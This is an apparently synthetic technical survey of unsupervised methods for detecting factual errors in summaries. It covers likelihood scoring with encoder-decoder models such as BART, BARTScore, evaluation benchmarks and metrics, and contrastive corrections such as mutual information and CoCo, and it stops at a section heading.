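# Detecting factual errors with pretrained encoder-decoder models and no labelled training data

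## Factual errors, encoder-decoder models and how detectors are tested

Some of what summarisation systems write is not supported by the source text. A factual error detector compares a summary with its source and marks the unsupported parts. The direct way to build one is to train it on summaries in which people have marked the errors. Such labels are slow and expensive to collect, so several research groups have tried to do without them. Most use an existing model, often one that already writes summaries, and look at the probability it assigns to a statement given the source.

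*Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (Zhu, Qi and Lau, 2023) gives an example of the task. Lilly asks Marshall if he wants to go out tonight. He can't, because he is short of money. She offers to pay, and he replies that he wouldn't let a woman pay for him. A correct summary is "Lilly offered to treat Marshall and he rejected." The summary would be wrong if the last word were "accepted".

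Simple checks do badly on this pair. The two summaries share seven of their eight words, so a measure that counts overlap with a correct summary barely separates them. Checking for words missing from the chat doesn't help either, since neither "rejected" nor "accepted" occurs in it. A detector has to recognize that Marshall's last message is a refusal.

The systems that researchers used to test these detectors often made errors. Zhu and colleagues examined six summarisation systems, none newer than 2022, and found at least one error in 33.3% of the sentences about chats and 41.9% of those about meetings. The rates for a current model may be very different.

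### Supported by the source, or true of the world

"Factual error" here means a statement in a generated text that its source does not support, even if the statement is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about the London mayoral race that does not mention the year of the election. The journalist's summary and one model's summary both correctly give the year as 2016, but by this definition both contain a factual error. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, call a summary with such true additions accurate but inconsistent. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, likewise treat the article as the whole "world" against which to judge a summary.

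Maynez and colleagues argue for a looser standard that accepts additions from background knowledge if they are true and improve the summary. The choice of standard made little difference for the systems they studied, because over 90% of the additions from outside the source were false. But the pretrained systems had the largest share of true additions, so the choice probably matters more for stronger models. A detector that checks only the source should flag a true addition, and its user has to decide whether to count that as a false alarm.

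### Classes of error

Detectors differ in the kinds of error they catch. Pagnoni and colleagues classified the errors in news summaries, and Zhu and colleagues adapted that classification to dialogue. The table uses Zhu and colleagues' examples, lightly shortened. In the dialogue, Lucas is waiting at an airport for Vanessa, who has had trouble with her flight. Other flights are full because students are returning from holidays. Lucas calls the airport and hears of a flight to New York at 9:45 p.m., and Vanessa says she will book it.

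| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A main participant, such as the subject or object, or its attribute | Vanessa is waiting at the airport |
| Predicate | The verb or relation | Lucas has emailed the airport |
| Circumstance | A detail such as place or time | Lucas is waiting at the train station |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | Vanessa is trying to get another ticket for themselves |
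| Link | The relation between two statements, such as cause | Vanessa will book the flight because students are returning |

A second distinction applies to each of the first three classes. An intrinsic error combines words from the source wrongly: Vanessa and the airport both appear in the chat, but Lucas is the one waiting. An extrinsic error uses words that are not in the source, such as "emailed" or "train station". Marshall's "accepted" is an extrinsic predicate error. Pagnoni and colleagues had instead put everything from outside the article into a single class, which doesn't show whether the added word was a name, a verb or a place.

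The classes are very uneven in size. The 1,340 summary sentences that Zhu and colleagues labelled contain 256 entity errors and 106 predicate errors, but only 62 coreference, 48 circumstance and 41 link errors, plus 42 that fit none of these five classes. A detector's score on circumstance errors is therefore based on only 48 cases, and getting a few of them right or wrong by chance can change it a lot.

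Later schemes divide the errors differently. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) adds "circumstantial inference", a plausible conclusion that is hinted at in the conversation but not stated. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) has classes specific to dialogue, such as attributing a statement to the wrong speaker. Neither kind fits easily into the table above, and results on the older classes may not carry over to them.

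### How a model assigns a probability to a given text

An encoder-decoder model has two parts. The encoder reads the whole input, such as a dialogue, and turns it into a sequence of vectors. The decoder writes the output from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the tokens so far and the encoder's vectors, which it accesses through a mechanism called attention, to give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write a summary, the system picks a likely token, appends it and repeats.

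Forced decoding uses the same machinery but takes the choice of token away from the model. One feeds the decoder the tokens of an existing text and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. The text can come from another system or from a person. The result is a probability for each token $y_t$ of the text $y$, given the source $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Their product is the probability of the whole text of $m$ tokens:

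$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Every extra token makes this product smaller, so a long text would look bad merely for being long. The usual remedy is to take logarithms and average them, which gives the likelihood score:

$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Scores are zero or negative, and a score closer to zero means the text is more probable. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, include a weight for each token in the sum. They tried several weightings and found none better than equal weights, so they used equal weights.

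In an invented example of the formula, "Marshall rejected the offer" is four tokens, and a model that has read the chat gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61, −0.22 and −0.69, and their average is −0.80. If "accepted" replaces "rejected" with a probability of 0.05 and the other probabilities stay the same, its logarithm is −3.00 and the average falls to −1.15, so the wrong sentence scores 0.35 lower. In a twenty-token sentence, the same substitution would lower the average by only 0.07, because the change is divided by twenty instead of four.

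Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, give example scores from a model that scores one sentence given another. For the input "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid.", an exact copy has an average token log probability of −0.13. Replacing "Madrid" with "Berlin" lowers that token's log probability from −0.10 to −10.34 and the average to −1.06. A detector needs errors to lower the score in this way, but the correct paraphrase "Jason attended the University of Madrid" also lowers the average, to −0.57, nearly halfway between the scores for the copy and the error. The model penalises unexpected wording as well as wrong content, and summaries reword their sources much more freely than this paraphrase does.

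### What training puts into the probabilities

These probabilities come from two rounds of training. The first, pretraining, uses large amounts of ordinary text and no summaries. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) replaced stretches of words in documents with a single mask symbol, shuffled the sentences, and trained the model of the same name to restore the originals. T5, from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), also learned to fill in missing stretches of text. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed whole sentences that looked important and trained the model to regenerate them from the rest of the document, which is closer to summarising.

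Learning to restore damaged text teaches a model to use its input, but also to predict what usually comes next. Lewis and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where the damage removes all information about the source, BART is a language model. Its predictions then depend only on the language prior, meaning what its training makes likely regardless of the source.

Fine-tuning continues the training on documents paired with reference summaries, most of them written by people. Common datasets are CNN/DailyMail (news articles with bullet-point highlights), XSum (BBC articles with single-sentence summaries) and SAMSum (short chats with summaries). Fine-tuning raises the probability of each reference summary given its document, so a token's probability comes closer to measuring how likely that token is at that point in a summary of the document.

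That is still a different question from whether the document supports the word. Maynez and colleagues note that this kind of training does not necessarily reward faithfulness. The reference summaries are also imperfect. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate the consistency of CNN/DailyMail summaries from 1 to 5. The references averaged 4.47, while summaries from BART, T5 and PEGASUS scored between 4.85 and 4.94. Many references contained links and teasers for other articles, which the raters took for made-up content. A model fine-tuned on such data learns to give some probability to statements that the source does not support.

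None of this training uses texts labelled for factual errors, which is all "unsupervised" means here. The scoring model (the pretrained model whose probabilities are used to judge the text) may well have been trained on hundreds of thousands of human-written summaries. A developer may also use labelled errors to choose the cut-off below which a score counts as an error, as Zhu and colleagues did.

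### The labelled collections

Testing a detector does take labels, and five collections supply most of them.

- QAGS: Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had three annotators give a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence of 235 CNN/DailyMail and 239 XSum summaries, and averaged the majority verdicts into a score per summary. (QAGS is also the name of their detector.)
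- FRANK: Pagnoni and colleagues labelled 2,250 summaries from the same two news collections, 4,942 sentences in all, with classes of error.
- SummEval: Fabbri and colleagues had the output of 16 models on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
- The SummaC benchmark: Laban and colleagues put together six existing news collections, FRANK and SummEval among them, and reduced every label to consistent or inconsistent.
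- DiaSumFact: Zhu and colleagues labelled 475 summaries of chats and meetings with the classes in the table above.

SummaC includes FRANK and one other of the five benchmarks, so a good result on SummaC partly reflects a good result on FRANK. Four of the five cover only news.

The labels are also less reliable than the scores computed from them suggest. In SummEval, three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary, and Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings. The experts reached good agreement (0.71, where 1 is perfect) only in a second round, when they could see each other's scores. For QAGS, Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum.

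### The measures

Take 100 summary sentences, of which 90 are correct and 10 contain an entity error. A detector flags 12 sentences, and 6 of the flags are right. Its precision on entity errors is 6/12, or 0.5, and its recall (the share of the real errors it found) is 6/10, or 0.6. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

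In this example, the F1 for the class "error" is 0.55. The detector did not flag 88 sentences, and 84 of those had no error. The F1 for the class "no error" is 0.94.

There are several ways to turn these into one number. The macro average is the mean of the F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The micro average pools all the decisions and computes a single F1, so common classes count for more. Balanced accuracy, the main measure in SummaC, is the mean of the share of errors that the detector flagged (6/10) and the share of correct sentences that it left alone (84/90). A useful baseline for comparison is a detector that never flags anything.

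| Measure | The detector | Never flags |
|---|---|---|
| F1, entity error | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| F1, no error | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Macro F1 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Micro F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Micro F1 does not distinguish between the two. This matters for DiaSumFact, where 853 of the 1,340 sentences are correct. Macro F1 does better, but Zhu and colleagues include the "no error" class in their average. That class is much the easiest, so their macro figures overstate how well detectors find actual errors, and the per-class scores are a better guide. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that two different formulas are called "macro F1" and that they can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions. The DiaSumFact figures match the simpler formula, the mean of the per-class scores.

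Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of consistent summaries in their six collections ranges from about 6% to 91%. A detector that gave every summary the same verdict would get high plain accuracy on some of these collections. Balanced accuracy requires a yes-or-no output, so they chose a cut-off for each method on each collection, using labelled data separate from the test data.

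Correlation with human ratings needs no cut-off. Suppose people rate three summaries 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, and a detector scores them −1.0, −1.2 and −3.0. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and here it is 0.91. Spearman correlation depends only on the order, which is the same in both lists, so it is 1. Kendall's tau also depends only on order. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the detector had swapped the first two summaries, tau would be (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

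Differences between systems can easily inflate a detector's correlation with human ratings. If one system writes accurate summaries and another writes bad ones, a detector that only recognises each system's style will correlate with the ratings. Pagnoni and colleagues found this in FRANK, where one question-answering detector seemed to correlate with human judgments over the whole collection, but the correlation almost vanished within the output of any single system. They therefore report partial correlations, which remove the effect of system and dataset. Fabbri and colleagues compare systems with one another instead of individual summaries, so figures from the two papers are not comparable, even for the same detector.

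The remaining measure is accuracy on pairs. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect statement about the same source, and the detector succeeds if it gives the correct one the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both use a set of 373 such pairs from news. The test suits likelihood scores because it only compares two scores, so there is no need to decide whether −0.80 is good or bad in itself. *Reference Matters* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2023) presents a harder version built from dialogue. Annotators corrected faulty summaries with as few changes as possible, so the two summaries in a pair are nearly identical. BARTScore, the likelihood score of Yuan and colleagues, was higher for the corrected summary in 25% of 793 pairs from SAMSum, higher for the faulty one in 22%, and tied in the other 53%.

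## Scoring a whole text by its likelihood given the source

The simplest method uses the likelihood score as it stands and treats a low score as a sign of factual errors.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a model trained to turn articles into summaries should assign more probability to a good summary than to a bad one, and that a good summary sticks to its source. They say many earlier measures used a pretrained model only to turn words into vectors for comparison, which left the output layer, the part that predicts words, unused. Likelihood scoring uses the whole model for the task it was trained on and needs no human ratings. If they are right, every improvement in summarisation models should also give a better detector.

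A high likelihood may indicate a good text without showing that the source supports it, because the probabilities also reflect wording, length and choice of content. Whether this matters in practice depends on how large these effects are compared with the effect of a factual error.

### From translation to summaries

The idea comes from machine translation. Thompson and Post trained a model called PRISM to translate between 39 languages and used it to score other systems' translations. The main version scores an English translation by its likelihood given a human translation in English, as if PRISM were translating from English to English. A second version uses the likelihood given only the foreign source, which is the score this section describes. In a 2019 competition for methods that judge translations without a human reference, this second version would have beaten every entry in every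 language pair.

PRISM did substantially better with a human translation as input, though. It could even rank systems that translated much better than it did. A factual error detector has only the source, with no human-written reference to use as input.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, used the probability that a translation model gives its own output to detect hallucinations. They trained a German-English model, ran it on about 1.3 million held-out sentences, and had professional translators check 3,415 of the more suspicious translations. The translators found 294 hallucinations, including one in which a sentence about moving into a room and opening the windows became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The average log probability was the best detector that works without a reference translation, and about as good as the best detector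 that uses one.

This is good evidence that likelihood can detect errors, but of a different kind. Guerreiro and colleagues only counted translations that were detached from the source, and explicitly excluded mistranslated names and dates. When a whole sentence is unrelated to the source, most of its content words are improbable, so the average likelihood drops a lot. One wrong name in a summary is harder to detect because it lowers the average much less.

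### BARTScore's weights and directions

BARTScore applies the same idea to summaries, with BART as the scoring model. Yuan and colleagues settled on equal weights for all tokens, which makes it the likelihood score. They also tried ignoring very common words, giving rare words more weight, and weighting each token by its prior probability within the summary. Giving rare words more weight probably adds noise, because they are hard to predict even when they are right, although it also emphasizes names, which are rare and often wrong.

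The input $x$ and the scored text $y$ can be any two texts, which gives several versions of the score:

| Input | Text scored | Yuan and colleagues' name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Summary | Faithfulness | Whether the summary could come from the source |
| Reference summary | Summary | Precision | Whether the summary's content is in the reference |
| Summary | Reference summary | Recall | Whether the summary covers the reference |
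| Both of the last two, averaged | | F score | Overall overlap with the reference |

Only the first version compares the summary with its source. The others compare it with a reference summary written by one person. The reference leaves out most of the article, so a correct statement can be missing from it. The first version also needs no reference summary.

It also matters which text is the input and which is scored. Thompson and Post noticed that their model penalised an output less for dropping part of the input's meaning than for adding something new. This suits summaries, which have to leave things out but shouldn't add anything.

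Some later work on fact correction, where a system edits a false claim until it agrees with a piece of evidence, reverses the order and computes the probability of the evidence given the claim. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (Huang, Chan and Ji, 2023) uses BARTScore in this way to evaluate corrected claims. *Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does the same, on the grounds that a well-supported claim should account for the evidence.

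The reversed score seems worse for finding factual errors. Suppose the evidence is that "One Dance" is a song by Drake, a Canadian rapper. A claim that the song is by a Mexican should make the word "Canadian" less probable, so the score would probably catch that error. But if the claim also gave a made-up release date, the score might hardly change, because the evidence contains no date. A claim also gets a better reversed score if it repeats more of the evidence. That may explain an odd result in Santra and colleagues' tests on general-knowledge claims with the model Llama 2. A baseline that prompts the model with retrieved text got a better BARTScore than their method (−2.39 against −2.59), although its edits were clearly worse on a measure that compares them with the reference corrections (41.7 against 49.4). BARTScore figures from fact correction are not comparable with those for summaries.

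### Results on factual errors

Yuan and colleagues tested the source-to-summary version on three sets of news summaries: Rank19 and the CNN/DailyMail and XSum halves of QAGS. Rank19 is the 373 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence from *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), for which Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers check the output of summarisation systems. They released the annotations as test data after finding that existing entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another, did not detect the errors well enough.

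The best version overall used BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. The plain model and one further tuned on paraphrases did worse on all three sets. ROUGE-2, in the first row of the table, counts shared pairs of adjacent words.

| Method | Rank19 (accuracy) | QAGS-CNN (Pearson) | QAGS-XSUM (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.630 | 0.459 | 0.097 |
| PRISM | 0.780 | 0.479 | 0.025 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 0.836 | 0.735 | 0.184 |
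| The same with prompts | 0.796 | 0.719 | 0.094 |
| Humans | 0.839 | – | – |

On Rank19, BARTScore gets about 312 of the 373 pairs right, and humans get about 313. With so few pairs, chance could easily move either score by four percentage points, but BARTScore is still far above guessing. The task is relatively easy, though, because the source is a single sentence instead of an article and the detector only has to pick the better of two statements.

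The QAGS correlation of 0.735 accounts for about 54% of the variation in the human ratings, while the correlation of 0.184 accounts for about 3%. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since annotators agreed much less on XSum. It may also matter that XSum summaries are further from the wording of the article and that the scoring model was trained on a different kind of summary. The source of the XSum summaries in QAGS could also contribute, because they came from a BART model. Its errors are mostly phrases to which it assigned high probability, and another BART model may well do the same. Yuan and colleagues don't separate these explanations. On the expert consistency ratings in SummEval, the same version of BARTScore fell between the two QAGS figures, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38.

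Adding prompts made all three results worse. Yuan and colleagues put each of 70 short phrases, such as "in short" and "to sum up", in front of the summary, computed the score, and averaged over all 70. Almost all the phrases helped with ratings of content overlap, but only a few helped with ratings of factuality, so the average included many that didn't. They don't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that "in short" makes it clearer that a summary comes next, which improves the model's predictions of what the text will cover, but the phrase carries no information about whether Marshall rejected or accepted Lilly's offer.

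### How averaging dilutes an error

Thompson and Post's sentence about Jason and the University of Madrid shows two problems with the average. The first is that an awkward but true sentence can score lower than a fluent false one. "Jason went school at University of Madrid" is bad English but has the right content. Its average log probability is −1.43, because the model rated "to" more likely than "school" and "the" more likely than "University". The fluent sentence that puts Jason at the University of Berlin scores −1.06, so any cut-off that flags the false sentence also flags the true one.

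The second problem is dilution. The "Berlin" error lowered one token's log probability by 10.24, but averaging spreads that drop over the whole text. The table shows how much the average falls at three text lengths, starting with the 11 tokens of the Madrid sentence (counting the full stop and the end marker). The second row is for a more plausible wrong name that lowers the token's log probability by only 3.

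| Fall in the token's log probability | Fall in the average, 11 tokens | 30 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.24 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 3.00 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A CNN/DailyMail reference summary is about sixty tokens long. The correct paraphrase "Jason attended the University of Madrid" scored 0.44 below an exact copy. Length dilutes the effect of a single error more than the effect of rewording, because a summary that rewords its source usually does so throughout. So the difference in score between a correct summary that stays close to the article's wording and one that moves further away can easily be larger than the effect of a wrong name.

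Summing the token log-probabilities instead of averaging them would keep the full penalty for an error. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers this fix but rejects it because it favours summaries that are too short.

In this example, the lowest single-token score works better than the average. It ranks the sentences correctly, with −10.34 for the false sentence, −7.21 for the awkward one and −2.01 for the paraphrase. This is only one example and may not hold in general, but it is a reason to look at individual words or phrases instead of the whole text.

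### What else moves the score

He and colleagues measured some of these other effects directly. They took the reference summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, damaged them in various ways, and checked whether the average score fell as it should. These are the results for source-to-summary BARTScore with the model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail:

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reference summary | −1.38 |
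| The same, with its last four tokens repeated 10 more times | −1.49 |
| Repeated 20 more times | −1.22 |
| Repeated 30 more times | −1.09 |
| A copy of the whole article | −0.37 |

Ten repetitions lower the score, but 20 or more raise it above that of the intact summary. Each repetition makes the next one easier to predict, and the many easy tokens pull up the average. The score also failed a test in which He and colleagues cut off the end of the summary.

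These tests are a bit unfair to a factual error detector. Repeating a phrase adds no false statement. A copy of the article is useless as a summary, but it can't contain a factual error in the sense used here, so a high score for it is correct. He and colleagues also ran tests that do create errors, by negating sentences or by swapping names, nouns or verbs within the summary. They don't list BARTScore among the failures on those tests.

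The copy scores 1.0 higher than a person's summary of the same article, while the "Berlin" error would lower the score of a summary of that length by only 0.17. A summary that copies most of its sentences but gets a name wrong could therefore score well above a correct summary written in new words.

He and colleagues also found that the score depends on which model wrote the text. They fine-tuned two sizes each of BART and T5 on CNN/DailyMail and had each of the four models score the summaries of all four. Every model scored its own summaries highest. The larger BART scored its own summaries at −0.278 and the larger T5's at −0.389, while the larger T5 scored its own at −0.226 and the larger BART's at −0.344. There were no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but the two rankings can't both be right. The gaps of about 0.11 and 0.12 are roughly two thirds of the amount by which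 the "Berlin" error lowers the score over 60 tokens. He and colleagues advise against scoring a system with the model it is built on.

### Minimal pairs

If differences in wording, length and authorship hide the errors, the score should work well when these are held fixed. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) provides such a test. Annotators edited the reference summaries of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles, inserting exactly one error in each edited version with as small a change as possible. For instance, one annotator changed football clubs' quota of "homegrown" players to "foreign" players. This gave 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. The annotators had to produce a particular class of error for 693 of them and could choose freely for the other 196.

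BARTScore gave the correct summary the higher score in 91.9% of the first group and 93.4% of the second, the best result among 12 measures in both groups. In the first group, it did best on names and other entities from outside the article (97.4%). It did worst on wrong times and places (85 to 86%) and on wrong pronouns and other references (86.7%).

Ma and colleagues then pooled the summaries of all the articles and tested how well each measure separates correct ones from faulty ones. They used ROC AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, even if the two are about different articles. Guessing gives 50%. BARTScore got 60.1% on the first group and 57.4% on the second. A question-answering detector did best on both, with 71.5% and 71.2%.

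An invented example shows how both results can be true. For one article, the correct summary scores −1.0 and the faulty one −1.1. For another article, whose summaries are harder to predict, the scores are −1.6 and −1.7. The correct summary scores higher in both pairs, but the second correct summary scores below the first faulty one, so any cut-off misclassifies at least one of the four.

Some of BARTScore's low AUC is probably due to errors in the reference summaries. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of these summaries may contain errors, which would put faulty summaries in the "correct" group. The comparison within a pair is hardly affected, because both summaries share the old error. However, the question-answering detector faced the same problem and still did better. In practice, a detector usually has to judge a single summary, so the AUC is the more relevant figure. The pair result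 is useful for choosing between two near-identical versions of a text, such as a summary before and after an edit.

Even for pairs, 92% may be too optimistic, because people wrote these errors. Ma and colleagues found that a BART summariser gave the edited summaries much lower probability than its own output, so the errors may be easier to detect than those a system makes. Gao and colleagues built pairs from dialogue summaries in which summarisation systems had made the errors, and BARTScore was higher for the faulty version almost as often as for the corrected one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because those texts are chats instead of news. BARTScore does well on Rank19, where systems also made the errors, but those systems are older than BART.

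Some of the pairs that BARTScore got wrong point to a problem other than dilution. In one article, burglars came through an elevator shaft that several businesses use. An annotator changed "communal elevator shaft" to "private elevator shaft", and BARTScore did not score the correct version higher. It also failed when an annotator replaced an old record player with a black and white TV in a summary about a couple who love the 1960s. When another annotator replaced the woman's name in that summary with "Tim Horton", 11 of the 12 measures got the pair right. A random name is improbable with or without the article, but a private elevator and an old TV fit their sentences so well that a model could assign them a high probability without using the article.

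## Correcting the score for what the model would have written anyway

Plain likelihood combines support from the source with the language prior, so a high score for "private" in front of "elevator shaft" doesn't show which of the two made the word probable. *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that has often seen "green leaves" in training and writes it in a summary of a text about red maple leaves. *CoP* (She, Geng and colleagues, 2022) points out that plain likelihood can also misjudge a correct summary because it isn't fluent, as it did with "Jason went school at University of Madrid".

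The prior may matter most where errors begin. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, computed the entropy of the model's prediction at each token of 500 XSum summaries in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many words instead of a few. For BART fine-tuned on XSum, it averaged 3.12 at the first token of an unsupported stretch and 2.39 at supported tokens. They explain that a model that is unsure how to continue falls back on words that were frequent in its training. The figures fit this explanation, but also a simpler one, that names and numbers are hard to predict and often wrong.

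To correct for this, the methods score the text twice with the same model, changing the input for the second run, and take the difference, called the contrastive score. Anything that affects both runs equally, such as a general preference for common phrases, should cancel out. The methods differ mainly in the second input they use.

An invented example shows the options. The source is "Anna is flying to Oslo on Friday. She will stay with Kim for a week. Her boss isn't happy about it." The summary is "Anna jets to Oslo to see her sister." Nothing in the source makes Kim her sister, so "sister" is a factual error. "Jets" is correct but an unusual choice of verb. Suppose the scoring model gives three of the words these probabilities:

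| Word | Source | First two sentences masked | Empty source | Source plus the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jets | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.30 |
| Oslo | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| sister | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Plain likelihood uses only the first column. It makes "jets" the most suspicious word, with a log probability of −2.53, against −2.30 for "sister".

### Mutual information

The simplest second input is no source at all. The contrastive score is then

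$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

which is the pointwise mutual information of the source and the summary. The usual definition is $\log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$. Since $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the $p(x)$ cancels and leaves the difference. The score is positive if the source makes the summary more likely, zero if the two are independent, and negative if the source makes the summary less likely. Like the likelihood, it splits into one term per token. In the example, "Oslo" gets 5.86, "jets" 3.69 and "sister" only 0.22, so the error now stands out clearly.

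The definition is symmetric in $x$ and $y$, so one could equally measure how much the summary raises the probability of the source. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) uses this direction to evaluate summaries. The two directions would give the same number if the probabilities were exact, but *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization using Pointwise Mutual Information* (2021) notes that they may differ when a language model estimates the probabilities.

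*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) compared mutual information with plain likelihood on pairs of news summaries, one correct and one faulty. Mutual information averaged over tokens was generally the best of the four scores tested. With this score, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM ranked the correct summary higher in 72.4% of the XSum pairs.

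On CNN/DailyMail it chose correctly only 9.6% of the time. The faulty summaries there were sentences copied from the article, which can mislead out of context. Plain likelihood did better on these pairs, and Tam and colleagues suggest it is less biased towards copied text.

This bias follows from the formula, which gives a word credit for appearing in the source even if the summary uses it wrongly. If the summary were "Kim jets to Oslo", the source would make "Kim" far more likely than an empty input would, so the wrong name would get a good score. Mutual information should therefore be better at finding extrinsic errors, which bring in new words, than intrinsic ones, which misplace words from the source.

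Mutual information also depends on how rare the words are. "Oslo" scores 5.86 mostly because the name is unlikely without the source. A correct but easily guessed word, whose probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9 with the source, scores only 0.41. When scores are averaged over a whole text, summaries full of names therefore tend to score higher than summaries in everyday words, even if both are correct.

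Subtracting the prior only where it is likely to do harm can limit such side effects. Van der Poel and colleagues do this while the model is writing, at tokens where the entropy exceeds a threshold. When they applied the rule to existing summaries with BART, the score of the first token of an unsupported stretch fell by 0.13 on average, while the scores of later tokens in the stretch and of supported tokens both fell by 0.07. The rule therefore did not separate those later tokens from supported ones.

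### CoCo: masking the relevant part of the source

Xie and colleagues derive a similar difference from a causal argument. They treat a summary $Y$ as the joint effect of the source $X$ and the language prior $K$. Let $Y_{x,k}$ be the outcome when both are present, and let a star on $x$ or $k$ mean that it is absent.

1. The total effect of source and prior is $Y_{x,k} - Y_{x^*,k^*}$.
2. The effect of the prior alone is $Y_{x^*,k} - Y_{x^*,k^*}$.
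3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the effect of the source, $Y_{x,k} - Y_{x^*,k}$.

A summariser can't work without its knowledge of the language, which rules out the more direct approach of comparing outcomes with and without the source in a model that has no prior. The subtraction avoids this problem because the term with neither source nor prior cancels, leaving the ordinary output minus the output of the same model without the source.

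The argument determines which two runs to compare, but not the scale on which to subtract one from the other. Xie and colleagues mention several options and choose token probabilities, without taking logarithms, because they consider them effective and convenient. They call the resulting score CoCo, short for "counterfactual consistency".

They don't use an empty source for the second run. They report that it can push the model into a state in which it gives almost zero probability to every token, because it never met such an input in training. Instead they mask the parts of the source that are relevant to the summary. They also count only key tokens, such as nouns and verbs, because conjunctions and punctuation have high probabilities that would dominate the average. If $Y'$ is the set of key tokens and $x'$ the masked source, then

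$$\text{CoCo} = \frac{1}{|Y'|} \sum_{y_t \in Y'} \left[ p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}) \right]$$

For Anna's trip, "Oslo" scores 0.69, "jets" 0.07 and "sister" 0.01. The error, "sister", has the lowest score, but "jets" is only slightly higher. The difference cannot exceed the first probability, so a correct word that the model finds unlikely scores low however much the source contributes to it. Subtracting logarithms would have given 2.08 for "jets" and 0.11 for "sister".

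Xie and colleagues illustrate CoCo with an article in which Tiger Woods says he is ready to compete for a fifth Masters title after practising at Augusta National on Monday. The summary is "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday." CoCo scores "American" at 0.0251, "Augusta" at 0.4115 and "Monday" at 0.6346. Woods is American, but the article doesn't mention it, so the word counts as a factual error.

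They take the low value as a sign that the word came from the prior. That may be right, but they give only the differences between the two runs, not the probabilities themselves. If "American" had a probability of 0.03 with the full article, its CoCo value would be low whatever the prior was, and plain likelihood would have flagged it too. The example would be more convincing if the word had a high probability in both runs.

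The table compares four mask sizes, with BART as the scoring model. A span is five tokens with the relevant one in the middle. The values are Pearson correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| What CoCo masks | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSUM | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 55.79 | 19.02 | 42.67 |
| Spans | 57.28 | 18.71 | 43.57 |
| Sentences | 58.84 | 24.08 | 42.04 |
| The whole document | 55.27 | 19.57 | 41.18 |

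Xie and colleagues argue that a small mask lets the model guess the hidden words from their surroundings, while a very large one weakens the effect of the prior. The four results on QAGS-CNN differ by at most 4 points, which chance alone could easily produce with 235 summaries, so they don't confirm this explanation.

CoCo did clearly better than the other detectors it was compared with. The best of those on QAGS-CNN, a question-answering detector, scored 49.18. But the comparison did not include the plain likelihood from the same BART model, so it does not show whether the subtraction helps.

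### HaRiM+: comparing with an empty source

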